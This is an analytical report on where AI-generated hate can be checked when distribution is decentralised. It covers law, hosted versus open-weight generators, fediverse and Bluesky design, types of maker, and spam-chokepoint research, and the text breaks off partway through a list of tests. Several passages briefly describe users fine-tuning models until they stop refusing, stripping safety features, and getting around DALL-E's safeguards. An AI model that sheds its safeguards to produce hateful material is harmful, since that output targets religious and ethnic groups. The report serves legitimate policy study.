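# Where to intervene against AI-generated hate when no single company controls its distribution

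## What is synthetic hate, and when does its distribution lack a chokepoint?

Synthetic hate is content, made or altered with generative AI, that attacks or demeans people for a protected trait, such as their religion, ethnicity or sexuality. It can be an image, a video, a song, a cloned voice or plain text. Generative AI produces all of these from a short written instruction (a prompt), so the maker needs no skill in drawing, editing or music. Some of the AI models that do this are free to download, and some of the social networks where people post the results have no single owner. When someone makes hateful content with such a model and posts it on such a network, it is far from obvious who could keep it from its audience.

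There is no agreed definition of hate speech. Car and Immenkamp (2025) compare several official definitions in *Hate speech*, a briefing for the European Parliament. The United Nations' 2019 strategy covers any communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of who they are. The Council of Europe's 2022 definition adds expression that justifies or spreads hatred, and it explicitly lists disability, gender identity and sexual orientation. Both are much broader than most criminal statutes. "Synthetic" is easier to define. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), an investigation of AI imagery on social platforms, includes pictures and videos made wholly or partly with generative tools, along with deepfakes, in which software puts one person's face or body onto existing footage.

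CyberWell, a nonprofit that monitors antisemitism online, describes a range of cases in its study *AI-Generated Antisemitism*. In one, an X user started with a real photograph of Zohran Mamdani, then a candidate for mayor of New York, eating with Orthodox Jews. The user had Grok, the AI model built into X, turn it into a video that acts out the blood libel, the old false accusation that Jews kill Christian children for their blood. In another, on TikTok, a squirrel in religious Jewish dress steals a bag of money from a bank. A third is a song celebrating the deaths of Jews, made with the music generator Suno during Israel's war with Iran in June 2025. It came from a single creator and spread to every major platform.

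The squirrel video is the difficult case because it contains no slur and no human being. In *AnimalFarm*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) studied images of this kind, in which animals or other non-human characters stand for a group of people, a device used in Nazi propaganda and earlier. They sent 14,250 requests for such images to image generators, which returned a picture 92.1% of the time, and 95.9% of those pictures were hateful. The best of five detectors caught 73.9% of the hateful pictures, and most caught fewer than 58%. Detectors often missed them because they classified pictures without people as harmless. Whether an image is hateful depends on whom it attacks, and the image may not show its target.

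CyberWell collects only antisemitic material, so these examples show one target among many. *The Use of AI by Extremist Actors on Social Media* (2026), by Violence Prevention Network, a German organisation that works against extremism, found that extremists from several ideological camps use images that appear to be AI-made.

### Lawful in one country, criminal in the next

Most synthetic hate is lawful in the United States. The First Amendment stops the government from punishing an opinion, however hateful, and in *Matal v Tam* (2017) the Supreme Court reaffirmed that speech can't be banned for being offensive. The exceptions are narrow. Under *Brandenburg v Ohio* (1969) a state may punish a call to violence only if the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. The Congressional Research Service's *The First Amendment* explains that "mere advocacy" of force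 is generally protected. By that standard the squirrel video is protected speech, and the song very probably is too. The Mamdani video might at most lead to a defamation suit, because it shows a real, named man.

The First Amendment restrains only government, not private companies. Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, shields platforms from liability both when they leave a user's post up and when they take it down in good faith. In the United States, then, action against synthetic hate depends mostly on what companies and communities choose to do.

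Some of this material is illegal in the European Union. A 2008 EU decision obliges member states to criminalise public incitement to violence or hatred on grounds of race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin, as well as public denial or gross trivialisation of genocide where that is likely to stir up violence or hatred. Car and Immenkamp report that every member state has criminalised incitement on those grounds, but the EU list omits sexual orientation, gender and disability, so an image that demeans gay people can be an offence in one member state and lawful in another.

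Germany's central provision on hate speech is section 130 of the Criminal Code. *Revising section 130 of the Criminal Code*, by the anti-discrimination organisation BUG, quotes its original wording, which applied to anyone who "incites hatred against segments of the population" in a way capable of disturbing the public peace. The section also covers denial and trivialisation of the Holocaust. According to an article in the legal journal *JUSTICE*, it can cover conspiracy stories about Jews if they at least implicitly incite violence. France punishes public incitement to racial hatred with up to a year in prison and a €45,000 fine, according to Service-Public.fr's *Incitement to racial hatred*, and also criminalises Holocaust denial.

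French authorities are now applying these laws to an AI model's output. In November 2025, several ministers reported Holocaust-denying posts by Grok to the Paris prosecutor, calling them "manifestly illicit" (Jamaica Gleaner, 2025). Prosecutors have since sought charges against X and its owner, Elon Musk, including complicity in Grok's denial of crimes against humanity, according to Arab News' *French prosecutors seek charges against Elon Musk and X*.

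### One image, from maker to viewer

A man who wants a picture that mocks a religious minority may well learn how to make one on a forum. *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces* (2025) describes a thread on 4chan's /pol/, an anonymous political message board, where users discuss AI tools and share finished propaganda under the label "memetic warfare general". His next step depends on which of two kinds of generator he uses.

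A hosted generator runs on a company's own computers. The man types his prompt into an app or website, and the company can inspect it, refuse it, keep a record of it or close his account. The company can also tighten its filter for every user at once or withdraw the product, as OpenAI did with its video generator Sora in March 2026 (for business reasons, CyberWell notes). Sora's users had no private copies to keep using. But a company may still grant a request it could refuse, and the Mamdani video and the song both came from hosted generators.

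Training an AI model means setting a very large collection of numbers, called its parameters or "weights". The developer of an open-weight model publishes these numbers as a file, which anyone can copy to their own computer and use to run the model. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) describes this as "unrestricted local deployment". The developer doesn't see the user's prompts and has no account to close. Users can leave out a safety filter that comes as a separate program, and if the developer has trained the model to refuse, they can train it further until it stops refusing.

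Nobody can recall such a file once it is released. A downloaded copy works as well as the original and needs no connection to its publisher. If the developer deletes the download page, people who already have the file can still use it or upload it elsewhere under a new name. Releasing a safer version does not overwrite copies of the earlier one. A licence can forbid hateful uses, but to enforce it the developer would first have to find out who is breaking it.

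Our man takes the open-weight route. He downloads the model from a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face or Civitai, where users upload models for others to use. From the same site he downloads an add-on model, a much smaller file (often of a type called a LoRA) that adapts the large model to one style, person or subject, in his case a particular caricature. The site's staff could have removed the add-on before he found it. Once he has both files, he works on his own machine, and no other company is involved until he posts the picture.

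He posts it from an account on a social media server, whose moderators can delete the post or expel him. The server's operator rents machines and a connection from a web host, which can cancel the contract. Viewers open the post in a browser or in a phone app, which most of them got from Apple's or Google's app store. Payment companies don't carry the picture, but they may process the donations that keep the server running, subscriptions to the model-sharing site, or the man's earnings from his followers. The last group is the receiving community, the people on other servers whose moderators decide whether to accept posts from his.

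Each of these services is a layer, meaning one kind of service that hateful content or its maker depends on. EU law already distinguishes some of these layers. The Digital Services Act, as Car and Immenkamp summarise it, sets separate duties for web hosts, for online platforms (including app stores and social media) and for platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every platform must let users report illegal content and must act on the reports, but the law cannot force any of them to search for it. The strictest rules apply only to the largest platforms, and no independently run server of the kind the man uses is anywhere near that size.

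### How posts travel when no company runs the network

On Instagram, this chain would be shorter because Meta runs the whole service. When its moderators delete a post, it disappears for everyone there. Three other designs spread out the power to remove posts, each in a different way.

The fediverse is the largest network of independently run servers that exchange posts through a shared protocol, ActivityPub. Its roots go back to 2008, and Mastodon, its best-known software, adopted ActivityPub in 2017. In *Governance on Fediverse Microblogging Servers*, Kissane and Kazemi (2024) report that it grew from about 6,000 servers and 2 million accounts in early 2022 to more than 29,000 servers and 10 million accounts by the summer of 2024. Meta's Threads began connecting to it in 2024, so one very large company now participates.

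A post moves through the fediverse much as email does. The author's server stores it and sends a copy to each server where the author has followers. Those servers keep their own copies and show them to their members. If a member shares the post, that member's server notifies the servers of their followers, and the post can keep spreading in the same way. When the author's server deletes the post, it sends out a deletion notice, but nothing compels other operators to honour it. As Zhang, Hwang and colleagues explain in *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (2025), a server's moderators have no say over what another server allows. They can only refuse all exchange with it, which fediverse users call defederation. Arregui-García, La Cava and colleagues found in *On the Effects of Decentralized Moderation on Network Robustness and Information Diffusion* (2026)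 that such local blocks influence which servers a piece of information reaches.

In practice, the fediverse is more concentrated than its design suggests. Mastodon's website offers newcomers an account on the project's flagship server, and *The Activist's Guide to the Decentralized Social Universe* (Légitime and Suresh, 2026) describes a pull towards a few large servers and hosting firms. A large server's moderators can cut a small server off from much of the audience by blocking it. But people on the small server can still talk to everyone else, and a user who loses an account can open another elsewhere or set up a server.

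Bluesky runs on a different protocol, the AT Protocol, which divides a social network into parts that separate organisations can run. According to *The Astrosky Ecosystem* (2026), a user's posts sit on a personal data server, and a relay collects new posts from all the data servers into one continuous stream. Apps and moderation services read the stream and build what people see. When a post contains an image, the service behind the app takes the post from the stream but fetches the picture itself from the data server, as *Onions in the ATmosphere* (2026) explains. Moderation can also come in layers, with independent labelling services tagging posts and users choosing which services to follow.

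A Mastodon account belongs to its server and can be lost if the server disappears. On the AT Protocol, each user has a permanent identifier, and a public directory records where their data is currently stored. A user banned by their host can therefore move to another and keep their identity and followers, provided they still have a copy of their data and control of the identifier.

So far most users have stayed with the company. In 2024 Bluesky's own servers held 98.9% of users' data, and *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026) cites this concentration as one source of the company's continuing power. Bluesky also runs the default moderation service. Légitime and Suresh point out that its direct messages go through the company rather than the open protocol, and that relays are expensive for anyone else to operate. The directory is a single shared resource, and *Characterizing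 Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) retrieved 66.9 million identifiers from it. In early 2026 a plan to hand the directory to an independent Swiss association was under way.

*Introducing Hubble* (fig, 2026) lists Blacksky, Northsky and Eurosky among the other hosts. Bluesky Report's *Independent ATProto infrastructure* announced that people could now use Bluesky without relying on any of the company's equipment, and that the first few had done so. The 98.9% figure is two years old and has probably fallen. Even so, Bluesky's moderators can hide a picture from nearly everyone on the network for as long as nearly everyone uses the company's app.

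Nostr is more decentralised than either. Instead of a conventional account, each user holds a cryptographic key, signs posts with it and sends them to several relays, simple servers that store posts and deliver them on request. If one relay's operator refuses a post, the others still have it. *Graffiti* (2025) groups Nostr with the AT Protocol because both rely on relays and on labelling services that users opt into, but Nostr has no dominant company in Bluesky's position. Its distribution is still not perfectly even. Apps tend to come with a preset list of relays, which draws traffic to those relays. Nostr posts are also mostly text, so a picture usually sits on an ordinary web host and the post only links to it.

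### What would count as a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a layer with so few providers, and providers so hard to replace, that acting there affects most of the traffic. Legal scholars and network researchers have tests for this, which need a separate discussion. A single Mastodon server is not a chokepoint, because there are tens of thousands of others and an expelled user can be posting from one of them the same evening. This return by another route is called displacement, and the main thing to find out about any layer is how much of it to expect.

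A network can therefore lack a chokepoint even when some of the layers around it have one. The man's picture can reach the fediverse through any of thousands of servers, but many of its viewers may use an app from one of two phone app stores, and he may have found his add-on model on one of a handful of sites. Each layer has to be examined separately to see whether it really is narrow and whether the people who run it could act without doing more harm than good.

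Interventions also differ in whether they aim to reduce supply, which is how much synthetic hate people make or can get hold of, or exposure, which is how much of it others see. A small supply can get wide exposure, as with the 307 posts in CyberWell's whole collection, which drew more than 30 million views. If Bluesky's moderators hide the man's picture, exposure on that network drops to almost nothing, but he still has the model and the add-on on his computer and can make another picture in a few seconds.

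## Who makes synthetic hate, with which tools, and where does it spread?

Someone could run an open-weight model at home and post to the fediverse, like the man in the example, but nobody has shown that he is typical. When researchers have identified the tool behind a piece of synthetic hate, it has usually been a commercial app. They have found most of their material on TikTok, Instagram, X, Facebook and YouTube, which is also where most of them looked.

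### What researchers have found on the large platforms

CyberWell's collection of 307 posts is the most detailed. Between January 2025 and February 2026, its staff searched those five platforms with detection software and a dictionary of antisemitic keywords, and trained analysts checked each find against the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's working definition of antisemitism. Critics say this definition can treat hostility to Israel as antisemitism, but that dispute doesn't affect most of the collection. The most common themes were portrayals of Jews as greedy (33.2% of posts), mockery or denial of the Holocaust (21.5%) and violent rhetoric against Jews after attacks or during wars (21.2%). Nearly all of the posts date from June 2025 or later, and most are in English.

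CyberWell publishes the spread across platforms, and the share that each platform later removed, as percentages. The counts below follow from them.

| Platform | Posts | Removed | Removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 110 | 97 | 88.2% |
| Instagram and Facebook | 115 | 77 | 67% |
| YouTube | 57 | 16 | 28.1% |
| X | 25 | 5 | 20% |
| All | 307 | 195 | 63.5% |

The figure for X rests on 25 posts and would be weak evidence by itself, but CyberWell's 2025 annual report, where X supplied 37% of the posts, put its removal rate at a similarly low 29.46%. TikTok's 88.2% probably overstates how often it removes hateful videos in general. CyberWell has trusted-flagger status with TikTok, Meta and YouTube, so moderators probably review its reports sooner than an ordinary user's. A third of the posts in the collection call for or justify violence, which platforms remove more readily than other hate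 speech.

Removal also often came late. The platforms took down 87.3% of the posts that called for or justified violence, but posts of that kind drew about a third of the collection's 30 million views.

The Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a US nonprofit, published *AI-Generated Imagery and the New Frontier of Islamophobia in India* in September 2025. Instead of searching by keyword, its researchers picked 297 Hindi and English accounts on X, Facebook and Instagram that had large followings and regularly posted hateful content. They went through the accounts by hand and found 1,326 AI-made images and videos attacking Muslims, posted between May 2023 and May 2025. Some showed Muslims as snakes in skullcaps, and others sexualised Muslim women or illustrated conspiracy theories such as "Rail Jihad", the claim that Muslims sabotage trains. Hindu nationalist news outlets, including OpIndia,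 both made and spread such images.

Very little of this material dates from before June 2024. One peak came in March 2025, when pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli were in fashion. The 462 posts on Instagram drew 1.8 million likes, comments and shares, more than twice as many as the 509 posts on X.

The center counted 187 posts that users or researchers had reported for breaking platform rules. Only one, on X, had been removed. That is hard to reconcile with Meta's 67% removal rate in CyberWell's collection, since Meta owns both Instagram and Facebook. CyberWell's flagger status and the violent content in its sample may explain part of the gap, but Meta may also enforce its rules less in India. The two collections were built too differently to show which of these explanations is right.

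For *Generation ‘Slop Jihad’* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism, spent six months following supporters of jihadist violence on TikTok. It found 150 videos made wholly or partly with AI on 71 accounts, with 5.4 million views in total. Most of the videos glorify attackers and are closer to terrorist propaganda than to hate speech. Others mock the dead for their religion, including fake potato-chip adverts that feature a young man whom Islamic State killed in its massacre at Camp Speicher in Iraq. The same search terms turned up little on Instagram and Facebook.

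After ISD's researchers watched five of the videos, TikTok began recommending more of them, although the researchers had not liked, followed or shared anything. This greatly helps makers who want an audience, because strangers see their videos without looking for them. Mastodon's home feed, by contrast, shows mainly posts from accounts a member has chosen to follow, so a new account with no followers reaches almost nobody.

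Violence Prevention Network describes German accounts including a far-right one on Instagram with 24,000 followers that pairs portrayals of dignified blonde families with portrayals of threatening migrants, an Islamist one with about 1,600 followers, and a conspiracist one with more than 410,000. Its staff presume that AI produced the images but don't name any tools.

Other widely viewed AI videos are political fakes that do not necessarily attack anyone for a protected trait. Euronews' *Wave of AI videos showing far-right protests in Europe spreads online* (2026) covers one batch on TikTok. The protests never happened, and several of the German videos contain messages favorable to the far-right party AfD, according to Faktenfackel's *KI-Videos erfinden Massenproteste auf TikTok*. Counting these videos as synthetic hate, rather than synthetic propaganda, would inflate the total.

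### Which tools, and how anyone knows

CyberWell's analysts traced many of the TikTok clips depicting Jews as greedy to Sora, and a popular joke that Jews believe everything "was promised to them 3,000 years ago" to videos made with Google's Veo 3. ISD saw people put terrorists into dance videos with the apps PixVerse and Viggle, and turn Islamic State's official releases into anime with filters in the video editor CapCut. An article from GNET, the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, lists Sora, Grok and PixVerse among the apps behind AI videos on social media, and notes that all of them let new users make something for free. All of these tools are hosted. People who want hateful pictures have had little reason to switch to tools that aren't, since the hosted generators that Chu and colleagues tested mostly complied with such requests.

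Some people who make synthetic hate never have to ask an AI tool for anything hateful. *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026), from the online extremism research network VOX-Pol, describes jihadists who use AI interior-design apps to create pictures of luxurious rooms, usually with a television playing a propaganda video. Far-right users make images of the Christchurch mosque attacker riding a child's pink bicycle, then overlay the number of people he killed. A company that checks prompts for hateful words would find nothing wrong with a request for a living room, and a request for a man on a pink bicycle looks harmless unless the checker recognises the man.

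Commercial apps may still be over-represented in these findings because of how researchers recognise AI content. CyberWell's analysts relied on watermarks, visible flaws, captions that mention AI and platforms' AI labels. Sora stamped its name on its videos, often with the maker's username, so CyberWell could follow the mark "Sora @fakejuice" across three TikTok accounts. An image made with an open-weight model on someone's own computer usually carries no visible mark, and if it is also well made, an analyst may take it for human work and leave it out.

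Suppose people posted 100 antisemitic videos made with hosted generators and 100 made with open-weight models, and analysts recognised 80 of the hosted ones but only 20 of the open-weight ones. Their collection would be 80% hosted, although the true split was even. Nobody knows the real recognition rates. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate mentions Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model, alongside the hosted Midjourney and DALL·E, but neither it nor CyberWell gives a count by tool.

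None of these researchers sampled the fediverse, Bluesky or Nostr, so their collections can't show how much synthetic hate circulates there. They can't show what proportion of all hate is synthetic either, because the researchers gathered only posts that were both hateful and AI-made. Estimating that proportion would require testing every post in a large collection, hateful or not.

*Synthetic Politics* (2025), a study of X posts about the 2024 US presidential election, reports that 12.33% of the images were AI-generated and that about a tenth of the users who shared such images posted 80% of them. Researchers could repeat the study on the fediverse and add a test for hate. They still wouldn't know which tools people used, because a detector that flags an image as synthetic doesn't normally identify the model that made it.

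*The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces* found that users in 4chan's "memetic warfare" threads discussed and used DALL-E, which OpenAI hosts, more than any other generator. 4chan ought to be the best place to find extremists with their own models, since its users are technically confident and mostly free of moderation, and users in these threads did swap guides to fine-tuning, meaning further training that adapts a model to a particular style or purpose. The study collected 900 images from April to July 2024 and ran them through a detector, which left 66 distinct AI-made ones. Of these, 28.8% were antisemitic and the same share racist. The sample is small and now old, and more than 800 of the 900 images came from an X account that reposts 4chan material, so it may better reflect what spreads outside 4chan than what its users make.

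A fringe site can still be centrally controlled. 4chan has one owner, who could delete any post on it, and so does Telegram, the messaging service where researchers found fake neo-Nazi images in 2023. When hate stays up on such a service, the operator has usually decided to tolerate it.

Some direct evidence shows extremists using models outside any company's control. Baele's chapter in *Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes how 4chan users adapted LLaMA, Meta's downloadable language model, into an antisemitic chatbot. Another GNET article cites investigations that found users in extremist communities mass-producing antisemitic content, some with open models stripped of their safety features and others by getting around DALL-E's safeguards. Baele nevertheless calls extremist use of generative AI "sporadic and disjointed".

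Neves (2026), in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*, argues that cybercriminals cause the most sophisticated AI-enabled harms, but that the boundary between them and violent extremists is eroding. If so, the skill to run a private model may spread to extremists. The known cases don't rule out that it already has, because a model on a private computer leaves researchers no evidence except its output.

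Hosted generators and large platforms probably account for most of the synthetic hate that reaches a big audience. The share made with open-weight models could be small or substantial, and it could grow if hosted generators became stricter, so today's split is a poor guide to what would happen after a crackdown.

### Four kinds of maker

Where blocked activity goes next depends a good deal on what the maker wanted, and the documented cases fall roughly into four kinds.

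Casual users of hosted generators are probably the largest group. The joke about what was promised 3,000 years ago circulated in comment sections until July 2025, when users began turning it into videos with Veo 3. In one YouTube clip, an Orthodox Jewish man wheels a full trolley out of a supermarket without paying and tells the police officer who stops him that the groceries were promised to his people. A clip like this takes one idea and a few minutes to make. Someone making one for a laugh may well give up if the app refuses, or may just reword the request. Many seem unlikely to learn to run an open-weight model for the joke, though no survey or experiment has tested this.

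Others do it for money, and some of them don't share the hatred. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) interviewed a devout Muslim in Pakistan who posts verses from the Quran on some accounts and runs others that push Islamophobic AI videos to British audiences. He said he earned about $1,500 a month from a single Facebook page.

A larger operation ran from Sri Lanka. ISD's *Hate for profit* (2025), an investigation with the Bureau, describes more than 100 Facebook pages and groups, with a combined 1.6 million followers, that posted anti-migrant content, often made with AI. The man at the centre of the operation claimed to have earned $300,000, according to Tamil Guardian's *Sri Lankan influencer cashes in on UK anti-migrant disinformation*. DeSmog's *Sri Lankan ‘Grifters’ Pumping Out AI ‘Energy Policy Rage Bait’* (2026) quotes him telling the Bureau that he targets old people "because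 they are the ones who don't like immigrants".

These operators change subject easily. The Sri Lankan newspaper Daily Mirror (2026), summarising a BBC investigation, reports that many accounts posting AI videos against immigration to Britain had earlier covered other topics, such as American politics. One page that claimed to be based in Yorkshire had an operator in Sri Lanka, and one of its videos passed 1.3 million views. Maldita.es' *TikTok polarization industry* (2026) found that some makers of AI protest videos on TikTok build up followers so that they can sell the account. These operators need a mass audience and someone to pay for it. The fediverse offers neither, so they are the makers least likely to move to a decentralised network. They may also be the most likely to switch to other subjects if hate stopped making money.

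A creator can also be motivated by both belief and income. An Instagram user called "jakegtv" makes fake news segments with AI. In one, which got 162,300 likes, pizza-shop workers are asked how long it would take to bake six million pizzas, a coded way of denying the Holocaust. He also sells antisemitic merchandise through his profile. His posts made up 5.5% of CyberWell's collection (about 17 posts) but drew 18.6% of its views (about 5.6 million). Removing his account early would have reduced exposure more than removing dozens of typical posts, unless he quickly rebuilt his following elsewhere.

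Committed extremists who run their own models come closest to the man in the example, and the 4chan users who adapted LLaMA are the clearest case. They had the skill and motive to carry on without any company's cooperation, and would presumably do so again. But committed extremists don't always turn to private models. Violence Prevention Network believes that an activist in the Identitarian Movement makes the images on the far-right German account with 24,000 followers. He runs a media company with links to the AfD's AI-made campaign material. A shop sells the images as stickers. It isn't known which generator he uses, but a propagandist who avoids slurs and violence could do most of this work with an ordinary subscription.

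Extremists also differ in the limits they accept. VOX-Pol found that jihadist AI images largely avoid human faces, which Salafi teaching forbids depicting, and gore, which might trigger moderation. The younger TikTok users ISD studied ignore such guidance and put famous attackers' faces into dance videos. An organisation's rules therefore restrain only some of the people who make material in its name.

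A raiding group cares more about hurting a particular target than reaching a large audience. The closest documented case among makers of synthetic hate is a TikTok subculture that calls itself Total Christian Death. ISD describes its members as fans of jihadist killers who troll victims, usually Christians, in revenge for attacks on Muslims such as the Christchurch shootings. Many put 269, the death toll of the 2019 Easter bombings in Sri Lanka, in their usernames. CyberWell found a similar use of videos based on the 3,000-years joke, which were posted in comment sections to mock victims of antisemitic attacks.

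Neither is quite a raid in the usual sense, in which many accounts attack one community at once. An earlier stunt better shows what AI could add to raids. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a YouTuber who covers AI, trained a language model on three years of posts from 4chan's /pol/ board and had a bot post tens of thousands of its messages there. By Baele's account, the board's human users took a long time to work out what was going on. Kilcher was not an extremist, and the board was already full of hate, so the stunt is weak evidence of the harm such a flood would do. But it does show that one person can produce as many posts as a raid used to need a crowd to write. The same flood aimed at a small fediverse server with a few volunteer moderators might reach only a few hundred people, but they would be its intended targets.

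## How can we judge whether a layer is worth intervening at?

A casual user making a joke, an operator seeking advertising money and an extremist with a private model each depend on different services. Blocking a service that all of them could replace in an afternoon would achieve little, even if a large company runs it. Legal scholars have studied this problem for more than twenty years, mostly for pornography, pirated music and counterfeit goods, and computer scientists have measured it for spam.

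### From the sender's computer to the viewer's

Zittrain (2003), in *Internet Points of Control*, identified five places along a piece of data's route where someone could stop it: the sender's computer, the sender's internet provider, the networks in between, the recipient's internet provider, and the recipient's computer.

The person who publishes illegal material is the easiest to hold legally responsible, but may be anonymous, live abroad or be one of thousands doing the same thing. The company that connects or hosts the publisher is easier to find but, under US law, harder to hold liable. It can close the account, but Zittrain warned that the activity may move to a more obscure host, "still only a click away" for most people. Spammers had already done this when mainstream providers shunned them, sending their mail through badly configured or deliberately lax servers overseas.

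A filter on the recipient's computer works only if the computer's owner wants it, so it suits parents and schools but doesn't stop a willing viewer. Zittrain thought the recipient's internet provider was the neglected option. It is local, the government can reach its equipment and money, and it has few competitors. In 2000 the ten largest American providers had more than 66% of the market.

A Pennsylvania law of February 2002 gave internet providers five business days to block images of child sexual abuse after formal notice from the state's attorney general. In September a judge ordered the provider WorldCom to block five addresses. A few of the sites soon went offline at the source, perhaps because WorldCom had alerted the companies hosting them. WorldCom blocked two others for all its customers everywhere because, it said, it could not separate Pennsylvanians from the rest.

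One of the addresses belonged to a page on Terra, a large Spanish host. Blocking Terra's IP address would have cut off everyone else who published there, so WorldCom persuaded Terra to remove the page instead. The judge had acted on the attorney general's affidavits without hearing from the sites' owners, and people who tried to open a blocked site got no explanation. beSpacific's *Regulating Internet Content* notes that a federal court later struck the law down. These problems arose even though the targeted material had no constitutional protection, which most synthetic hate does have.

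### Local companies, global hubs and private deals

In *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006), Goldsmith and Wu argue that national governments still control much of what happens online because they can coerce the companies on their own territory. One of their main examples, which Movius (2007) retells in a review of the book, is a French court's order in 2000 that Yahoo stop people in France from viewing Nazi material on its sites. A panel of experts had told the court that Yahoo could work out roughly where its visitors were. Instead of separating visitors by country, Yahoo removed the material worldwide, including for Americans, who had the right to see it.

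Another example is a company that tried to set up a "data haven" beyond the reach of any government on Sealand, a disused sea fort off the English coast. According to *Tangled Web*, another review of the book, it failed because governments put pressure on the intermediaries it needed to do business. A small Mastodon server run by a volunteer needs fewer such intermediaries.

Goldsmith and Wu concede that skilled users get round such controls, but argue that controls "need not be perfect to be effective". Movius replies that the people who get round them are an important part of the story. For synthetic hate, much depends on who they are. A control could look very effective in a count of clips because it stopped nine out of ten people who make them as a joke, yet stop none of the committed extremists, who are the most dangerous makers.

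*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why there are so few intermediaries to coerce. Large networks grow hubs because newcomers tend to connect to whichever member already has the most connections, and because a service becomes more useful as more people join it. SWIFT, the system banks use to send each other payment instructions, grew from about 500 member firms in 1977 to about 11,000 by 2016. The pull towards a few large Mastodon servers looks like the same process at an earlier stage.

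A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. According to an article in Lawfare, the United States and Europe used the chokepoint effect in 2012, when they pressed SWIFT to cut off Iranian banks. Using a hub this way requires jurisdiction over it and domestic laws and institutions that allow the government to act. In Farrell and Newman's account, the United States has both for financial messages, but for the internet it has only the jurisdiction and lacks the institutions to demand a cut-off, so it can monitor traffic but not block it.

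However, they add that markets with many suppliers and no need for shared infrastructure are unlikely to develop hubs. Web hosting is much closer to that kind of market than bank messaging through SWIFT is.

When a government lacks the legal power to block something, it may still get the result informally. In January 2012 millions of people joined an online protest against the Stop Online Piracy Act, a US bill that would have given copyright and trademark owners new powers over websites, and its sponsors withdrew it. In *Chokepoints* (2016), Tusikov shows that a small group of corporations, tacitly backed by the US and other governments, later carried out much of the bill through secret "handshake agreements". Her chapter *Revenue Chokepoints* explains that payment companies are powerful regulators because a website can hardly replace Visa, Mastercard and PayPal. They also have wide discretion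 over what counts as "inappropriate", which puts lawful sites at risk.

Tusikov adds the question of who authorised the decision. A method for cutting off sellers of fake handbags can work just as well against a political critic. Zhang and Sastry (2025) give the example of deplatforming in *Censorship Chokepoints*, a survey of censorship worldwide. Social media companies remove accounts for hateful posts, and repressive governments have them remove accounts for criticism.

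### Following the money behind spam

The classic measurement is *Click Trajectories* (2011), in which the computer scientists Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced spam from the email to the delivery of the product. One of them, Stefan Savage, told USENIX, an association of computing researchers, that he had been reading a history of the war on drugs at the time. He thought efforts to cut the drug supply had failed because of a poor understanding of how the trade worked, and that computer security had the same problem.

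One email they traced shows how many services a spammer needs. In October 2010 a network of hijacked computers sent an advertisement for Viagra. Its link used a web address bought from a Russian registrar (a company that sells domain names). A machine in China directed visitors to the shop, which ran on a machine in Brazil. The payment page was in Turkey, the bank that took the money was in Azerbaijan, and the pills arrived ten days later from Chennai in India.

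To find out which of these services spammers shared, the team collected nearly a billion spam links between August and October 2010. Automated browsers visited sites on the domains that accounted for 98% of the links. The researchers kept the shops that sold medicines, replica luxury goods or software, grouped those with similar pages, and traced them to 45 "affiliate programmes", businesses that run the shops and pay spammers a commission, typically 30–50% of each sale.

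The team then attempted 120 purchases, each with its own prepaid Visa card. Banks authorised 76 of them, and the team used the transaction records to identify the bank that took payments for each shop. There were only 13 banks. The team assumed that each programme used the same bank for all its shops, which was almost always true of the purchases, and worked out how much of the spam depended on each bank. Three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the goods.

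The other layers were concentrated too, as the table shows, but spammers could replace those services easily.

| Layer | Concentration | Replacing a provider |
|---|---|---|
| Domain registrars | One sold almost 40% of the spam-advertised domains | Under $1 for a name bought in bulk, from about 900 accredited registrars |
| Web hosting | 100 numerical addresses served over 80% of the spam | From about $30 a month, with thousands of hosts to choose from |
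| Banks | Three handled over 95% of the goods | Days or weeks of checks, set-up fees, and money held back as security |

The researchers kept ordering for four months to see whether the banks changed. Many programmes stayed with the same bank. Most of the others moved to another of the original 13, and only one new bank appeared.

Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks that issue credit cards should refuse certain online payments to the banks on this short list. They could keep the list current by making a few test purchases, which would take less time than a spammer needs to open a new account. Lecture slides by Paxson, a member of the team, later quoted someone in the trade who complained that "Visa is burning us with napalm" and said that in problem countries, a couple of programmes were lucky to get half of their payments through. One message is weak evidence of the size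 of the effect, but it fits the prediction.

### Why hate may have no such bottleneck

Spammers send email to sell things, and to reach Western customers they have to accept Visa or Mastercard. If they can't take payments, the money they spend on domains and servers is wasted. But people who spread hate often aren't selling anything. Someone who makes a mocking video for a laugh, or who raids a particular community to hurt it, has no merchant account to lose.

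People who make AI-generated hate for money resemble spammers more than other makers do, but viewers rarely pay them directly. The Pakistani operator with a Facebook page and the Sri Lankan network profited from attention on a platform, so Meta could end much of that business without a bank's help. Only those who sell goods or take donations, such as the Instagram creator with a line of antisemitic merchandise, depend on payments as spammers do.

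Most propagandists need views the way merchants need sales, so the service they depend on most is whatever puts their clips in front of people. On TikTok, that is a recommendation feed controlled by one company, while on the fediverse it is thousands of separate servers.

The method doesn't transfer easily either. A test purchase leaves a record that shows which bank was involved, but a picture posted for free seldom shows which model made it. The law also offers less support. Levchenko and colleagues saw a legal basis for refusing payments for regulated drugs, replicas and pirated software, but described herbal remedies, which were largely unregulated, as "a more complex issue". Most synthetic hate in the United States is likewise legal, though many people object to it.

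### Six tests for a layer

We can still use the method of listing every service an activity depends on and checking how hard each would be to replace. Adding the lawyers' concerns gives six things to check.

1. How much of the flow passes through the layer? The figure that counts is the share of hateful material, which can be very different from the provider's share of its market. A model-sharing site might supply nearly everyone who downloads models and still have no contact with people who use Sora or Grok.

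2. Can the people who run it see the content, and would they recognise it as hateful? The company behind a hosted generator can see both the prompt and the picture. A payment company sees a merchant's name and a category of goods. WorldCom could see only addresses. Even someone who sees the content may miss the point, as with the squirrel video.

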